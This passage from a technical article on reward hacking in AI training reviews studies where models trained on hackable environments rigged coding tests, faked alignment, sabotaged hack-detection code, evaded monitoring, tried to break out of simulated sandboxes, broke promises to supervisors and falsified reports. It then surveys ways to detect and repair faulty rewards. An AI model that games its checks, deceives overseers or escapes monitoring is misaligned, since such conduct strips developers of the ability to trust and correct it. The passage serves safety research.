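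MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat coding tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents mixed into its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments known to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at the same point in training, tests showed a rise in unrelated misbehaviour. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and, in about 12% of trials, sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

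Nobody had trained the model to do those other things, so they are evidence of generalisation. But the researchers had given the model knowledge of the exploits and chosen environments where the exploits worked. The study doesn't show how often a model would develop the same behaviour in training that developers had tried to keep free of such exploits.

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the models consistently hacked their rewards but did not consistently become misaligned. One of their most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests of misalignment, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time on one of them. It scored 5.5% or less on the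 others.

Two results from Golechha and colleagues also complicate the link from hacking to misalignment. In two of their four models, misalignment rose after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the documents may be part of the cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise. When Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described their solutions as honest. These models showed less misalignment than models that reasoned openly about the cheat.

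Other studies also find that the spread depends on the model and the set-up. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reward hacking learned through RL alone did not lead to egregious misalignment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests only whether training on some exploits makes a model use others. GPT-OSS models became more likely to use new exploits whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

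In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that used no invented documents. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that either a model had hacked during a real run or a reviewer had found to be hackable. Anthropic then tested the model on simulated tasks, some based on real security incidents from that summer. Another language model simulated the results of the trained model's actions, so the trained model had no access to real systems.

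The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It tampered with its own reward function, repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

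Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task. The experiment supports this for training that consists of exploitable environments. Real training runs contain far fewer of them, and the experiment doesn't show how many are needed to produce the effect. The published summary compares the model with the version from before this training, but not with a copy trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, which would help separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more practice at finishing tasks.

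The experiment also does not establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects imperfect environments contributed, but says cheating in training isn't the only cause of alignment problems. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

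Cheating alone doesn't prove that a model is pursuing the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this directly. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

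Such examples are only suggestive, because a model may recognise a test or follow its grader without mentioning it. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Telling it only that the grader likes one coding style wouldn't be enough, since the model might infer that users like it too. They set the grader against another party and reversed the two preferences in a second copy of the model:

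1. The first copy learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that the developer $D$ prefers the opposite.
2. The second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each produces $f$.

With $R$ for these rates and $G$ for the grader, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

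A positive value means the model follows the grader. A change from 90% to 99% can look small because the rate can't go above 100%, and using the logit avoids this.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They first tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

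They then used a more important choice. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise, and the last column shows the formula applied to those rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
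| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, perhaps because it already acted as if graders reward finishing. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Here the researchers implanted the beliefs, but the tendency to act on them came from a real training run. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so at least the gpt-oss-120b model seems to have learned more than the cheats themselves.

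The measure is more reliable for changes than for absolute levels. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, but it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute to weak training. The o3 results come from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and they don't describe the released o3, which had safety training. The researchers also can't rule out side effects of the documents, though differences between documents can't explain why the same documents had more effect on later checkpoints.

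### Other explanations for cheating

An agent can cheat out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests. The 2017 robot hand had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

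An agent can also misunderstand the task. Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell their untrained models the goal of each grid world, and telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. A misunderstanding can also make an agent look well behaved. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect.

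Anthropic's account of its security incidents suggests that the model may instead be aiming to finish the task and be reckless about how. This would explain some of the behaviour after the 80 environments. It fits the promise experiment less well. A model aiming only to finish would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded, but the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

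MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the explanation that the model in their 2025 study associated cheating with misalignment. If a model has read that misaligned models cheat, learning to cheat may also teach it to act like one. Their best evidence is that the wider misalignment disappeared when the training prompt called the cheating acceptable (a method known as inoculation prompting), although the model still cheated. If cheating alone had caused the misalignment, the prompt's wording shouldn't have mattered.

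Even a model that clearly follows its grader may not be pursuing reward for its own sake. It might be avoiding correction to protect another goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives. It might also have learned that the grader's rules are the real specification on coding tasks.

Under each of these explanations, the agent would respond differently to a change in the grader. Say the coffee-buying agent has learned to leave the filters box ticked because its judge sees only the thank-you page, and it then learns that the judge will read the shop's order records. An agent acting out of habit would keep leaving the box ticked until further training changed the habit. An agent that thought the filters were allowed would need someone to correct it. A reward-seeking agent would start unticking the box immediately, but might go back to leaving it ticked if it came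 to believe that nobody was reading the records.

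## Finding and repairing a failing reward

The training curve usually looks good even when the reward is failing, because it plots the reward model's scores, which the agent has learned to raise. Developers therefore have to check for problems while the run seems to be going well, using evidence that doesn't come from the reward model.

### Signs in a run that looks good

The clearest sign of a failing reward is a reward score that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a language model as judge and nothing to restrain the optimisation. The trained model's accuracy on test problems fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A smaller model in the same experiments learned to fill its answers with brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

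The independent measure shouldn't share training data with the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models to summarise and to answer users, then graded the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The larger reward model detected less hacking than PaLM 2.

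Hacking can also change behaviour in ways that developers can count. In the preference data for one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tasks, about 8% of answers were lists, and annotators preferred them no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and included fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. For a shopping agent, developers could track the number of steps, the share of attempts that end with the same few actions, and how often the agent opens the order details. A drop in length can be progress, as it was when the laundry-folding robot learned to work faster, so it is a reason to read the attempts before changing the reward.

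Disagreement between graders can also be a sign that a reward is failing. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal test accuracy increasingly differed in how they ranked the language model's outputs as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Developers can check for disagreement by scoring the top attempts with another grader. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, since both graders may make the same mistakes.

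Failed attempts to cheat matter too, because a model may later find a way that works. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the test code. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but they added checks that their own solutions failed, so they received little reward. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems, which were hard for them. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, now using print statements that always passed. A developer who looked only at step 20 would have thought the cheating had stopped. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. When the problems were easier, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating.

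For agents that change files or place orders, the most direct sign is a claimed success that the environment's own records contradict.

### An audit of 200 coffee orders

Suppose the coffee agent trains on many versions of its task, with different shops and products. Its average score has climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, but its success rate on held-out shops has stayed near 70%. The developers take the 200 highest-scoring recent attempts, one from each version of the task, and compare them with the shops' order records. They find 170 correct orders and 30 false successes, a rate of 15%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

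$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.05$$

More exact methods move the upper end slightly, to give roughly 10–21%.

Taking one attempt per version matters because attempts at the same task tend to fail together. If the 200 attempts had come from 20 versions, ten from each, and results within a version had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 54 independent attempts, and the interval would be about 8–27%.

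The developers had decided beforehand to tolerate a false-success rate of at most 5% among top-scored attempts. Even the low end of the interval is twice that, so they should stop optimising against this reward. They don't need to check more attempts first. They also audit 200 top-scored attempts from an early checkpoint and find 8 false successes (4%, with an interval of about 2–8%), so the rate has risen during training. Neither figure is an estimate of the error rate over all attempts, which would require a random sample.

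They then read the 30 failures. In 26 of them, the agent left an extra item ticked and finished on a thank-you page that didn't list the order. In three it bought a more expensive bag than necessary, and in one the payment had failed. If annotators label the 26 from the same last screen, they will make the same mistake as the judge, so the developers first need to give the grader access to the order records.

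The records also make the audit cheap. *MAADBench* calculates that a person takes 27.5 minutes to review one recording, so reviewing recordings of 200 attempts instead would take about 92 hours and cost about $1,800 at $20 an hour.

### Fresh labels and a retrained reward model

When an agent reaches behaviour that the reward model never learned to score, the natural repair is to label the agent's recent attempts and retrain the reward model on them. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it had stopped receiving new labels.

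The new labels should separate the misleading cue from real success. For the coffee task, that means comparing orders that end on the same thank-you page but have different contents. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies the same idea to length. The team built 66,000 comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length, so that length alone would reveal little about which answer was preferred. Older labels should stay in the training set so that the reward model can still judge clumsy behaviour.

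Retraining the reward model does not by itself change the agent's behavior. If the agent now unticks the box only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include an example less than 2% of the time, so the corrected reward will rarely have anything to reinforce. Returning to a checkpoint from before the false successes multiplied will often be quicker.

Ackermann and colleagues mention the cost of repeating this repair throughout training as a reason to look for other methods.

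### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble scores each attempt with several reward models. If they make different mistakes, one model's undeserved high score counts for less. A pessimistic version also subtracts the spread of the scores:

$$r_{\text{ensemble}} = \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_k) - \text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_k)$$

Suppose two of five models give 2 points to paying with the filter box ticked and the other three give −1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives the action a score of about −1.3. If all five models give it 2 points, the standard deviation is zero and the score stays at 2.

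Eisenstein and colleagues tested both situations on real preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Best-of-n selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's in 85.3% of cases on average. An ensemble of these reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high. In reinforcement learning, the true reward, as estimated by the larger model, fell most often with single reward models and least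 often with the five-run ensembles.

Diversity among the reward models mattered more than combining their scores pessimistically. Taking the plain mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse. Using the minimum or median also requires the models' scores to be on comparable scales. Comparisons can't determine the constant added to a reward, so Eisenstein and colleagues used a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

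The shift to lists and longer summaries also occurred with ensembles, because all the members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree on borderline cases but can all agree on a wrong score far from the training data. *OSReward* reports a similar limit, as a vote among its best judges gained only about a point.

Pretraining five models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, such as putting several scoring heads on one network or averaging the weights of several models into one. These designs save money by sharing more of the network, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will also share more mistakes.

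### Early stopping and regularisation

Developers can also limit how far they optimise the agent. In the second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The 400-step limit is specific to that run, so another team would have to find its own.

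Instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, as a KL penalty does, Ackermann and colleagues tried to steer the agent away from sharp peaks in the reward. With $J(\theta)$ for the average learned reward and $\theta$ for the agent's weights, gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how steeply the reward changes with the weights, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. At each update, the method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the weights so that the reward changes less steeply. The method raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

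The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on test problems after training with the judge and after training with a program that checked for the right answer and format.

| Regularisation | Trained with the judge | Trained with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| None | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8 | 75.7 |

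Gradient regularisation recovered most of the performance lost to the judge's errors, but the model still did worse with the best-regularised judge than with the program and no regularisation.

Ackermann and colleagues also improved an ordinary KL penalty by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. This raised a 1-billion-parameter summariser's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a different model with 1.5 billion parameters did not improve. They attribute the gain to training settling into a flatter region before each replacement.

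The size of the gradient can be a warning sign, since it rose when the policy began to hack the judge. But it also jumps after each change of reference policy, even if nothing is wrong. Gradient regularisation may also lead the agent into a region where the reward is wrong, if that region is broad and flat. The coffee judge probably has this kind of error, because it accepts every thank-you page, whatever the wording or layout.

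### Coarser reward levels

Reward models also give different scores to equally good answers, and an agent can learn from those differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, which is slightly more than it gave Farah.

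Their remedy is to replace the scores with a few levels. They score each answer four times with a random 2% of the reward model's internal units switched off, which gives an estimate of the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ around its score $r_i$. Treating the errors as bell curves, they calculate the probability that two true scores lie within a chosen distance $\Delta$:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - (r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - (r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

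$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Answers share a level if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Suppose four answers score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, and $\Delta$ is 0.5. The top two are equivalent with probability 0.85, and so are the bottom two, while 1.9 and 0.3 are almost certainly different. With a threshold of 0.8, the answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

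To test the method, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a deliberately flawed reward model. Four fifths of its comparisons favoured following instructions, and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. When levels replaced the raw scores, the language model hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

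They then tried four public reward models on three tests, with two strengths of KL penalty. Levels helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and never did significantly worse, although one mathematics result fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of its three runs broke down. All experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The method added about 15% to training time.

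Using levels also removes some real distinctions. One reward model went from treating 41% of equally good pairs as equal to 79%, but the share of unequal pairs it ranked correctly fell from 97% to 83%. Razin and colleagues found that an agent learns faster when rewards vary more, but Viswanathan and colleagues reply that only variation between answers of different quality is useful. Levels also can't correct a large, confident error. If unwanted filters score 2 and a correct order scores 1, the filters will still be on the higher level.

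### Recovering the reward an agent follows

Developers may know that an agent has gone wrong without knowing which feature of the reward it is pursuing. Beigi and colleagues infer this from the agent's behaviour with a method called IR³. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the model before reinforcement learning. A new reward model learns to pick out the trained model's answer, where answer $i$ has probability

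$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

Whatever reinforcement learning made more common therefore gets a high score. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks each score into contributions from features such as restatement or unnecessary caveats. Given 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, the method flags features whose contributions to those examples are at least two standard deviations above their normal level. Developers can then retrain with the flagged features removed from the reward or penalized.

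Beigi and colleagues tested the recovery step on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and real scores was 0.81 to 0.89. They say in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 throughout, but their results contradict this. In a test of over-optimisation, penalising the flagged features cut the gap between the proxy and true rewards from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.42 for a KL penalty. In another test, the same method cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

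The comparison gives IR³ an advantage, because it used labelled examples of hacking and the KL penalty did not. IR³ needs these examples, so it only works on hacks that somebody has already noticed. The 30 false successes in the coffee audit could serve as initial examples, but the published tests used chat models, not agents.

### Penalising shortcuts inside the model

Wu and Tang looked for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut to a high score and the other describing the job done properly. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two sentences across 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and tested it on the other 20. Attempts in which the model rewrote the test code scored much higher along this direction than honest attempts.

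Their best method reduces the reward $r$ of any attempt whose shortcut score is above average for its group:

$$r' = r\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\right) \quad \text{if } z > 0$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations above average and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. A successful hack earned 3.5 points. At $z = 1$, its reward falls to 0.9 with $\alpha = 1$ and to −1.6 with $\alpha = 2$. That probably explains why doubling $\alpha$ cut one model's cheating so sharply, from 84.0% to 24.9%. Honest attempts with above-average shortcut scores lose their reward too.

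| Training of Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model | Cheats when it can (%) | Problems solved honestly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test code editable, no repair | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Editable, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 |
| Editable, penalty on the shortcut direction | 24.9 | 12.0 |
| Test code not editable | 2.5 | 15.2 |

Locking the test code worked best. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method and present the open test code as a way to study hacking. The internal signal would be more useful where developers can't find or close the loophole. But an agent trained against such a signal might learn to cheat without triggering it, so it makes sense to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for audits.

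### Replacing the learned reward with a check

DeepSeek's team scored mathematics, programming and logic tasks with programs that compared final answers with known ones or ran code against tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team avoided learned rewards for these tasks because neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. The team still used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, where it had no such program.

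Computer-use agents need checkers, which are programs that inspect the software an agent has changed. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write checkers for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. A checker might query a browser's debugging interface, read an application's database or open a saved file. On 120 attempts that people had also judged, the checkers agreed with the human verdict 113 times, while a language-model judge agreed with it 95 times. Many of the judge's errors involved details that are tiny on screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

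The checkers needed debugging first. After ordinary software tests, Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's assessment of the same final state. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 by changing only the checker or its documentation, then rerunning the checker on the saved result. Agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This procedure can't find errors that the checker and the language model both make. The seven remaining disagreements with people in 120 attempts also matter, because an agent in training may find and repeatedly trigger the checker's mistakes.

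How developers combine the checks also matters. *OpenComputer* sets the reward to the share of checks that pass. Suppose the coffee task has five checks: an order exists, it contains the right bag, the quantity is one, payment went through, and nothing else is in the order. An order that also includes the filters passes four and earns 0.8, while an agent that leaves the shop without buying earns almost nothing. For training, a forbidden purchase should reduce the whole reward to zero or below.

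Programs can't reliably check some criteria. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with such criteria and left them out of the benchmark. That count is weak evidence of how common such tasks are in ordinary work, because the team had already selected tasks for being checkable. On a live website, developers usually can't read the database. A checker also misses anything its author forgot to check for, such as a marketing subscription added at checkout.

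For mixed tasks, developers can use programs to check everything that the records show, and use a learned reward only for the rest, such as the layout of a diagram. A failed check should override a high score from the reward model.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the instructions during training. The coffee agent's prompt might say, "In this practice shop, any order that reaches the thank-you page counts." Leaving the filters ticked still earns reward, so the agent still learns to do it. But because it is following its instructions, training is less likely to make it more willing to break instructions in general. Developers remove the sentence before deploying the agent.

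In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues described inoculation prompting as a way to suppress a trait later by bringing it out during training. Wu and Tang list it among existing defences against reward hacking. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, it removed the wider misalignment but not the cheating.

The method doesn't teach the agent to buy the right things, and the agent may keep leaving the box ticked after developers remove the sentence that permitted it. The method is most useful as a precaution when developers suspect that some of their environments contain loopholes they haven't found. They should close any loophole they know about.

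### Choosing a first repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while an independent measure stalls | The agent has moved beyond the labelled behaviour | Return to an earlier checkpoint, label fresh attempts and retrain the reward model |
| The agent claims success but the records disagree | The grader can't see the result | Check the environment's state |
| One format, phrase or action spreads through the attempts | The reward model has learned a misleading cue | Label pairs in which the cue and real success come apart |
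| Graders disagree about the highest-scoring attempts | One reward model has errors that others don't share | Audit those attempts, then use an ensemble of models with different pretraining |
| Graders agree but an audit finds failures | The graders share a blind spot | Give them new evidence, such as order records |
| Equally good attempts get very different scores | The reward model is oversensitive | Group the scores into levels |
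| The agent edits tests or reads grading files | It has permissions it doesn't need | Remove them |
| A program rejects good work or accepts bad work | The checker has a bug | Fix it and rerun it on saved final states |
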